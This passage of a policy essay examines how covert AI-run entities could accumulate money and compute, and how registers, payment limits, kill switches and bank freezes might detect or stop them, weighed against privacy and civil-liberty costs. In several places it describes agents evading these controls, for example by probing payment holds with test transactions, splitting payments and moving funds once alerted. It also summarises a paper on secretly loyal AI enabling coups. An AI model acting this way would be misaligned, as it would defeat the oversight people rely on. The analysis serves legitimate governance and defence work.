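Tips and money trails have helped investigators where sellers' checks did not. After an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. That December, the US Justice Department announced a Texas case in which a company and its owner had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to transfers from China. The US Senate evidently expects insiders to know more, since it passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

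Ownership checks can also miss who actually controls a buyer. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that are American-owned on paper but under Chinese control. The November rule may make this disguise more useful, because it requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but, according to Morrison Foerster, excludes qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent.

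We can't tell from these cases what share of smuggling the checks prevent, because nobody has a reliable total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips, but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The number of diverted chips was still unclear after the hearing (Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). Finding a chip in China also doesn't prove that someone smuggled it. Kenyon reports that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

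Smugglers have to move a physical object to a forbidden place, where someone may eventually find it. An AI-run entity that rents processors domestically has no forbidden destination to hide, so the same checks would probably work even less well against it.

### Who should report

Chip owners, cloud firms and data centres could each report part of what a supervisor needs.

| Who reports | What they know | What they miss | The 800 rented processors |
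|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Serial numbers, locations | Who rents the chips | 50 providers' fleets, no customers |
| Cloud firms | Customers, payments, hours, traffic | The purpose, and often the final user if a customer resells | 50 accounts with 16 processors each |
| Data centres | Tenants, electricity use | The tenants' customers | The providers, no customers |

If the entity bought the 800 processors instead of renting them, no cloud firm would have a record. But the processors and their servers would draw about a megawatt, roughly as much as 800 American homes, so the data centre's operator would know it had a large tenant.

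Cloud firms are the best source of information about who rents computing power, and records of chip ownership would make their reports easier to check. If a provider owned 2,000 processors but accounted for only 1,200, it would have to explain the other 800. Some would be idle or under repair, but a persistent gap could reveal an unreported customer or stolen processor time.

Cost is a serious objection. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022. They expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. A register that included customers with 16 processors would cover more customers and providers, so it would cost more. The burden would fall most heavily on small providers, but exempting them would give the entity an obvious place to rent computing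 power. Regulators would also have to enforce the duty, as American banks largely neglected their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Cloud customers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A rival with access to the register could estimate how large a model a company was training and perhaps when it would be ready. Sending reports only to the government would reduce this risk, but a leak of the government's records would do more damage than a leak from a single provider.

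Chip makers and cloud firms have raised practical objections to the bills in Congress. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could do it. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the remote-access bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud firms have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing is not an export.

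Foreign sellers are harder to regulate, because a provider abroad could attract customers by not checking who they are. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because those customers might find compute elsewhere and American firms would lose business. The US government has influence over foreign providers that need Nvidia's chips, and Stanciuc reports that Nvidia is applying the remote-access rules worldwide. Providers that use Chinese chips have less reason to cooperate.

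A cheaper design would leave small customers' records with the providers and let an authority ask all of them about a named company, as FinCEN already does with banks. This would protect most customers' secrets while letting the authority add up everything the inactive director's company rents under its own name. But someone would first need a reason to ask about her company.

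## Acting before the accumulation is complete

Registers, stake announcements and suspicious activity reports all describe past events. If reports arrive slowly, a small AI-run entity that grows quickly may already be large when a supervisor starts to investigate it.

### Growth during the delay

An investor who buys a large stake in an American company and may want to influence it has five business days to announce the stake, and must then report material changes within two business days, according to the SEC (2023). A passive investor can wait until 45 days after the end of the quarter to report a material change, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Amend Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2023), so the change may be 137 days old when it is reported.

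American banks have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it. If the activity continues, guidance from FinCEN (2025) schedules a second report for day 150, though banks may follow a different timetable and don't have to do a special review of the account in the meantime. A British company must report a change of controller within weeks, but otherwise confirms its register entry only once a year.

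The table shows how many times larger an entity would be after each delay, at three rates of growth. The slowest is the growth rate of the company with the inactive director. The middle rate is roughly how fast Archegos's positions grew in its last year.

| Delay | Grows 10% a month | Doubles every three months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (new large stake) | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
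| 30 days (first suspicious activity report) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 137 days (passive investor's update) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 24 |
| 150 days (follow-up report) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 32 |
| One year (register confirmation) | 3.1 | 16 | 4,096 |

If an entity's resources grow 10% a month, a 30-day delay hardly matters. An entity that doubled its resources every month would turn $10,000 into $20,000 in a month and $41 million in a year. After three years it would have $687 trillion, more than all the private wealth in the world, so nothing can keep growing that fast for long.

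Large purchases move prices against the buyer. When faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital traded uncontrollably one morning in 2012, prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where its trades made up more than half the volume, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The supply of processors is another limit, and Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, includes it among the factors that will determine how fast AI changes finance (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). Copies of one agent would also compete with each other for customers' limited attention.

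But these limits affect small entities much less. An entity with $10,000 must double its money ten times to reach $10 million, and even at that size it could buy shares in large companies without moving their prices much. It could also grow all at once by borrowing or stealing.

### Limits that apply before the money moves

A control that applies before a payment works even if nobody reads the reports. The simplest such control is a cap on each payment, but an agent can split a large payment into small ones. A velocity limit caps the total over a period. If a bank lets an agent spend at most $5,000 a day from an account, the agent can spend no more than about $1.8 million a year from it, however fast the company's income grows. To spend more, the agent would need more accounts, so velocity limits depend on identity checks and on someone adding up the spending across accounts.

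Businesses have started to offer such limits. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart planned to let customers set spending limits for agents and require approval before a purchase. The payments processor FIS wants agents to have their own virtual cards, with built-in limits and lists of permitted shops. Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions, according to *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026).

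Limits set by the customer protect the customer from the agent. They do little when the customer has stopped paying attention, unless the bank sets a default limit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can also stay within its spending limit and still exceed its authority. For example, it might spend a server budget on shares.

A bank could also require human approval for payments above a certain sum. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a human to approve everything agents do, but a threshold greatly reduces the work. In the earlier example of 1,000 small payments and one of $500,000, a person who approves only the largest has checked 91% of the money. To stop the agent from avoiding approval by splitting that payment, the bank could also require approval whenever the running total of unapproved spending reaches a set limit.

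*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment. Sheldon Mills expects customers to give AI agents standing permissions instead, with set limits and a right to withdraw them.

A waiting period gives people time to object. A bank might hold any large payment to a new recipient for a day, and an honest business can usually plan for the delay.

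Banks could also time their checks by growth instead of by the calendar. Suppose a bank had to speak to a company's owner whenever monthly spending had doubled since their last conversation, and held any spending above that level until they had spoken. The inactive director would get a call about every seven months, while the owner of a company that doubled its spending every month would get twelve calls a year. This would work even if the company split its business among four banks, because each bank would see its own share double. It would work less well for new accounts, which have no earlier spending to compare with.

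### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock trading offers the best precedent for controlling software that acts faster than people can. The brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of them. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete.

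On August 1, the old function began to process customers' orders and kept trading after filling them. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

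The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

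The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), known as the market access rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule therefore requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must directly control these checks, so a customer cannot turn them off. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

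The case shows that a limit has to be able to stop the software. Knight's $2 million limit could have prevented most of the loss if the firm had connected it to the router. The case also shows that adopting a rule does not ensure that firms follow it. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and outside software that firms poorly understand among the failings FINRA finds.

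Unlike Knight, which wanted its software to stop, a covert accumulator would try to stay below every limit. A broker's credit limit mainly protects the broker from losses, so it tends to rise with the customer's wealth. An entity with plenty of cash and accounts at several brokers could slowly build a stake without reaching any broker's limit. The Bank of England is exploring whether markets need a broader safeguard, and Breeden describes possible circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

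### Getting an instant payment back

Instant payments leave little time to intervene. In the European Union, an instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds. The sender's bank can later ask for the money back, but by then the recipient may have moved it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

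Britain also makes banks compensate many people who are tricked into sending a transfer to a scammer. In the scheme's first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to the scams it covers, and firms closed 83% of claims within five business days, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*.

That is a good result for victims, but it measures the money repaid to them, not the money recovered from thieves. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the thief may still have the money. An AI-run entity financed by scams could therefore keep growing after its victims were repaid. If an entity earned its money honestly, there would be no victims to claim refunds.

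### Denton's case for a financial chokepoint

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, suggested in 2025 that finance could provide an off-switch for AI agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Denton notes that many proposals to control AI focus on the chips used to train models. But a trained model can do much more once it has tools, and money is an especially useful one. An agent with money can hire people, buy compute and advertise.

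Payments are also easy to count, and most pass through a small number of intermediaries that can observe and block them. Governments already use these intermediaries to enforce sanctions. Denton argues that cutting an agent off from them could work as a de facto kill switch, because an agent without money cannot act on a meaningful scale in today's economy. The controls would only need to make unwanted behaviour difficult, and governments could relax them if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

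Denton lists five possible measures:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- closer management of the interfaces through which software reaches financial services
- restrictions on what agents can buy, or caps on how much they can spend
- a system for flagging unusual activity by agents and escalating it
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

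People would remain as free to use their own money as they are now, while agents would have a separate, restricted tier. A central bank might hold the emergency powers if financial stability were at stake, and a consumer regulator might run the register.

Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around this system. Denton answers that agents will need exchanges to convert their coins, because most hiring and purchasing still involves ordinary money. Even decentralised networks tend to develop large intermediaries, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. But Denton accepts that cryptocurrency may require new methods of control.

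Regulators have moved slightly in this direction. In November 2026, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet an agent controls, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

### Would a cut-off work?

Denton's claim about concentration is right for most agents today. Meta's Muse relies on Stripe, and OpenAI's payment feature relies on the card networks. The answer on cryptocurrency has weakened since 2025 because agents can now buy compute on Solana without converting their coins to dollars.

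A more basic problem with the restricted tier is that someone must know which accounts agents run. The inactive director's accounts are in her name, so they would be in the unrestricted tier. Caps also wouldn't prevent small abuses like the one in Denton's own example, in which an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user, a Washington Post journalist, to confirm the purchase.

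A cut-off works more slowly once an entity has spread its assets. Suppose the inactive director's company has $50,000 at each of four banks and $90,000 in stablecoins, and spends $30,000 a month on servers. Freezing one bank account would block about 17% of its money, and the agent could move the rest within minutes. If the authorities froze all four accounts at once, the agent could still pay for three months of servers with the stablecoins, provided the cloud firm accepted them. Suspending the servers would be faster. Either way, the authorities would need a complete list of accounts and suppliers before acting, because the first freeze would alert the agent.

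Even without deliberate misuse, freezes can seriously harm honest businesses. A company that misses its payroll may have lost its staff by the time the authorities lift the freeze. In the earlier example of a search for 100 accumulators among 10 million accounts, the most accurate detector flagged about 11 honest companies for every real accumulator. Freezing every flagged account would do more good than harm only if the harm prevented per accumulator were more than about 11 times the average harm to an honest company.

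If a week's freeze costs an honest company $5,000, freezing companies is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $55,000 of harm per accumulator. If the freeze destroys an honest business worth $1 million, that threshold rises to $11 million. A bank should therefore hold one payment and ask questions before anyone freezes a whole company.

### AI on the defenders' side

People cannot review payments fast enough to decide on every short hold, so banks and regulators will need their own software. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the regulator was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, which produce a billion rows of data a day. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) also reports that the FCA is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, including firms that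 set up companies for clients. The FCA currently regulates the conduct of about 35,500 businesses.

Sheldon Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor the financial system continuously and look for patterns that no single firm can see. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene.

Even a system that wrongly flagged only one row in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms a day from a billion rows. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. A second AI system could do the first check, but it might make the same mistakes as the original system.

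Shared models create a similar risk across banks. Mills warns that firms using the same model may behave alike. If four banks used the same monitoring model, an honest company that one bank wrongly flagged might lose access to all four accounts on the same day. An agent could also make small test payments to find out what triggers a hold.

Software should therefore be allowed to hold a payment for a day on its own, since people would be too slow and a mistaken hold would do fairly little harm. A person should decide whether to freeze a company's accounts, following a procedure written in advance. Knight had no such procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its staff made the problem worse while the software was still trading.

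## Limiting the costs to privacy and the balance of power

A written procedure for freezing accounts protects an honest company only after someone has flagged it. To flag the right companies, banks and supervisors would have to collect much more information about everyone, including people who have never used an AI agent.

### What the records would reveal

If a government adopted most of the measures that might expose covert AI-run entities, it would have records of who owns every company and who rents processors, a running total of each customer's holdings, and a declaration of which agent runs each account. To spot agents posing as their owners, banks would also need to know how each customer usually types and logs in.

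Payments alone can reveal a person's religion, politics or medical history, through regular transfers to a mosque, a trade union or a fertility clinic. The instructions a person gives an AI agent can reveal even more. If a woman asks her agent to find a divorce lawyer and pay from an account her husband can't see, she creates a record of her plans that wouldn't appear on a bank statement.

Hundreds of American agencies can already search the database of bank reports. Anthony (2026), a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress in May that the justification for collecting these reports has moved from tax evasion to drugs and then terrorism, and now seems to be turning towards fraud and immigration. Inflation can also expand collection without a vote. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1945, when that sum was worth about $180,000 in today's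 money, so banks now report transactions worth much less than those the rule originally covered.

### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private papers, by showing a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that this protection does not cover a customer's bank records. According to Mercatus Center's *Is the Bank Secrecy Act Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge*, investigators who suspected Miller of bootlegging had obtained his records from his banks by subpoena, without a warrant. The Court held that people who share information with a bank cannot reasonably expect it to stay private, a principle known as the third-party doctrine.

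Congress responded in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which lets customers challenge many government requests for their records in court. But the act exempts suspicious activity reports, and the Mercatus Center points out that people are likely to learn of a report about them only if the government prosecutes them.

The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) but left *Miller* in place. The police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The Court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because such records reveal nearly everywhere a person has been and people can hardly live without a phone. The Washington Examiner's *The right to be left alone* recounts Justice Anthony Kennedy's objection in dissent that the majority had given no limiting principle, so every future litigant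 would argue that their data resembled phone records more than bank records.

James Harper, a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made a similar argument after the IRS demanded the records of many Coinbase customers without naming them. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled against him in 2024. According to Baker McKenzie's *There is nothing wrong with the IRS serving John Doe summonses* (2024), the court distinguished a firm that only carries a customer's emails from one that receives information and uses it to run its own business. It put Coinbase in the second group, along with Miller's banks.

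A group of states supported Harper's appeal to the Supreme Court. They asked the justices to recognise a right to privacy in financial records, or at least to hold that *Miller* does not allow mass searches without a suspect (West Virginia Attorney General, 2025). The Court declined to hear the case in 2025. That refusal sets no precedent, although CryptoSlate's *Supreme Court confirms IRS right to access customer data from crypto exchanges* presents it as a victory for the IRS.

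The dispute intensified in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled on a request by police in Virginia for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery. The court held by six votes to three that people keep their expectation of privacy in location data even if they opted into Google's tracking, according to AP (2026). According to the official summary of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), looking at only a short period of that data still counts as a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the third-party doctrine, according to Reason's *In Chatrie, Neil Gorsuch reiterates his critique of 2 dubious Fourth Amendment* (2026).

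Solove (2026) argues in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that many of the principles in *Chatrie* conflict with *Miller*. People need both a phone and a bank account to live an ordinary life, and both require sharing data. But the Court did not overrule *Miller*, and it repeated *Carpenter*'s statement that location data is "qualitatively different" from bank records. Lower courts must therefore still follow *Miller*, although its legal basis looks weaker than it did a year ago.

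The distinction between carrying information and using it could matter a lot for AI agents. A user's instructions to an agent seem closer to stored emails than to a bank's own records, so the police might need a warrant to read them. If courts take that view, investigators could easily get records of the inactive director's payments but would need probable cause to get the logs that show who made the decisions.

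### Ownership registers in court

Small-business groups challenged the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. A federal court in Alabama ruled in 2024 that Congress had no power to pass it. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in December 2025, as Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025) explain in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*. The appeals court reasoned that the act effectively bans anonymous business dealings, which Congress can do under its power to regulate commerce between states.

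The Eleventh Circuit also rejected the Fourth Amendment argument. It relied on a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to report large cash transactions. Every covered company must give the same limited information in its ownership report, so officials have no discretion over whom to question. The act also restricts which agencies can see that information and for what purpose.

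The challengers asked the Supreme Court to strike the act down so that a future administration could not apply it to American companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The Court refused to hear that case and a related one on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling therefore stands, although FinCEN has exempted American companies. A requirement to file a short, uniform declaration that an AI runs a company would probably survive a similar challenge.

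Lower reporting thresholds have done worse in court. In 2025 FinCEN ordered money-service businesses in parts of the southwest border region to report cash transactions above $200 instead of $10,000. Anthony cites one small business that expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A Texas court found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment. FinCEN then issued a new order with a $1,000 threshold for an area with 3.2 million residents. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit kept a block on FinCEN's lowered threshold in place on different grounds, finding that the agency had probably broken the rules for making regulations (Welsch, 2026, *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*).

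In November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the European Union's highest court struck down a 2018 directive's requirement that member states let any member of the public see who owned a company. The court reasoned that an unlimited number of strangers could use the data to profile an owner's wealth and investments, and that the owner could do little once copies had spread. It considered public access a serious interference with privacy that went further than fighting money laundering strictly required.

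Several countries closed their registers to the public within days. The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive gives them access. But if the supplier's managers wanted to know who was buying its shares, they would have to show a legitimate interest of their own.

### Closed accounts and frozen protesters

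Banks can exclude honest people without suspecting any of them of a crime. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a small shop, and each alert on the shop's account takes two hours to review at $100 an hour. Two false alarms a year cost $400, so the bank loses $100 on the shop. Closing the account is cheaper than proving the shop innocent, and if similar shops also trigger alerts, refusing them all is cheapest. Bankers call this "de-risking".

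The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers or demands for extra paperwork.

A search for AI-run entities could also lead banks to close the accounts of small automated businesses. If banks closed one in ten of the 100,000 accounts wrongly flagged in the earlier example, 10,000 honest businesses would lose their bank accounts.

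Governments can also use banks against political opponents. In February 2022, truckers and others protesting Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa for weeks. The Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act and ordered banks to stop serving people involved in the blockades. The banks did not need a court order, and customers could not sue them for complying in good faith. Police supplied names, and banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million.

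The government revoked the emergency after nine days. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that invoking the act was unreasonable, and an appeals court agreed in January 2026. The courts also found that the measures violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches, according to a campaign group's statement in Canada Free Press, *Justice Centre disappointed Supreme Court will hear Emergencies Act appeal*. The judge noted that freezing joint accounts could leave relatives who had not protested unable to pay for necessities.

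In 2023, by contrast, an official inquiry had found, with some reluctance, that the government met the legal test for an emergency, but it criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. The government argues that the courts judged its decision with the benefit of hindsight, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the appeal, as CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) reports. More than four and a half years after a nine-day emergency, the protesters still have no final ruling. Court review can deter the next government, but it takes too long to help someone who needs money from a frozen account to pay rent.

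### Searches without a suspect

The police can also search bank reports first and look for a justification afterwards. In 2021, federal agents raided a vault of safe deposit boxes in Los Angeles and tried to keep everything in them worth more than $5,000. Johnson (2024), of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented some of the box holders, writes that the agents ran every holder's name through the database of bank reports to try to justify the seizures. An appeals court later ruled the search of the boxes unconstitutional.

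In 2024, a Republican-led House subcommittee documented another case. After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Bank of America gave the FBI, without a warrant or subpoena, a list of customers who had used its cards in Washington around that date. FinCEN also sent banks suggested search terms for payment messages, including "MAGA" and "TRUMP". The subcommittee had a political interest in the subject, but it relied on documents from the agencies and banks. Banks could just as easily search for customers of a particular AI product.

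Outsiders may get into the records as well. On November 24, 2026, FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to a "limited subset" of its systems. It took some systems offline but kept running the website where banks file reports. A spokesperson said investigators had no evidence at that point of a breach of the databases of bank reports or company owners (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*).

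*FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that FinCEN had not disclosed which systems the intruder entered, how long the access lasted, or whether anyone took or altered data. A breach of the main database would expose innocent customers. It could also let an AI-run entity that obtained the reports learn which of its accounts banks had noticed and what had given them away.

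### A system that can stop every payment

A government that could see and block every payment would have much of the power that an AI-run entity might gain by secretly accumulating resources. The government could cut off a newspaper's income or an opposition party's donations without arresting anyone. Private companies can do this too. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic messages. WikiLeaks later claimed that the blockade had cut its revenue by 95%.

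Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why AI could make such power more dangerous. People who seize or keep power illegally have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a small group needs far fewer people. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

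Financial surveillance currently depends on many people. Canada's freeze needed police officers to compile names and bank employees to act on them. Reading the bank statements of 260 million American adults once a year, at two hours each, would take about 290,000 full-time staff. Some of them would object or talk to journalists. If an AI system could do the same work for 50 cents a person, it would cost $130 million a year, which a government and several companies could afford, and it would need very few employees.

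But letting people or AIs gather resources in secret threatens liberty too. A group planning the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe might need money, compute and front companies, and AI agents secretly loyal to the group could gather them. If the law prevented anyone from adding up those holdings, the public might not learn of the plan until it was too late to resist. Some financial surveillance is compatible with freedom, since democracies have collected tax returns and required investors to disclose large stakes for decades without becoming tyrannies.

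The worst cases on both sides are speculative, so I would not settle this by comparing them. Among the smaller harms, those from surveillance are better documented. Banks have frozen protesters' accounts, while nobody has confirmed a case of an AI-run entity secretly building a fortune. The possibility of a coup also makes exemptions dangerous, because a register that left out government agencies and large AI companies would miss the groups with the best access to powerful AI.

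### What each safeguard gives up

Safeguards differ greatly in how much detection they cost.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| High thresholds | Records on most people and small firms | Small entities, and large ones that split their holdings |
| Warrants | Searches without evidence of a crime | Entities that have broken no law |
| Deletion | Reuse of old records for new purposes | Links that appear only over several years |
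| Split custody | Secret searches by one agency, and theft of everything at once | Little, apart from a short delay |
| Privacy-preserving proofs | Exposure of individual holdings | Anything outside the question agreed in advance |
| Independent audit | Abuse that nobody would otherwise discover | Almost none |

A higher threshold protects more people but delays detection. If a supervisor recorded only companies with more than $10 million, a company that started with $10,000 and grew 10% a month would stay out of the records for about six years, and one that doubled every three months would stay out for two and a half. Legislators should link the threshold to inflation so that its real value does not shrink, as the $10,000 cash threshold's has.

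The Cato Institute wants to require the government to get a warrant for financial records. This would barely hinder investigations that already have good evidence of a crime. But the company with the inactive director has committed no crime, so no judge could find probable cause. A court order with a different test could cover such cases. The judge might ask whether the company is very large and whether there is specific evidence that no human is in charge.

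A supervisor could delete old data and still detect rapid growth. A company growing 10% a month triples in a year, which 12 months of totals would show. The main loss would be old evidence of who first funded a company, which might have linked it to others.

With split custody, one agency could hold the totals under code numbers while another held the names. Neither agency alone could identify a large holder, and a hacker would have to break into both. If the second agency took two days to supply a name, an entity that doubled every month would grow by only about 5% in that time.

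Cryptography can sometimes produce a total without revealing its parts. Suppose a company owes three banks €40 million, €30 million and €20 million. Each bank splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for bank A | Part for bank B | Part for bank C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's loan | 12 | 55 | −27 | 40 |
| Bank B's loan | −8 | 21 | 17 | 30 |
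| Bank C's loan | 33 | −41 | 28 | 20 |
| **Sum sent to the supervisor** | **37** | **35** | **18** | **90** |

The supervisor adds the three sums and learns that the company owes €90 million, but not how much it owes each bank. Real systems use much larger random numbers so the parts reveal nothing. The method works only if the banks know they are all lending to the same company, so it would fail if the borrowing were split among seven companies with seven nominees.

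Independent audits reduce detection less than any other safeguard, but someone has to enforce them. A 2020 law required regular statistics on how often bank reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. Anthony testified that Congress was still waiting for them more than five years later. A stronger law could suspend an agency's access to the database until the agency published its figures.

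The first safeguards should therefore be split custody and audit, followed by a high threshold and a court order before anyone learns a name. A supervisor would then at first see the inactive director's company only as a code number with a large and growing total. The supervisor would have to persuade a judge that the total, and the lack of any sign of a human decision, justified identifying the director. If she turned out to be running the company, the supervisor would delete the file and an auditor would check the deletion.
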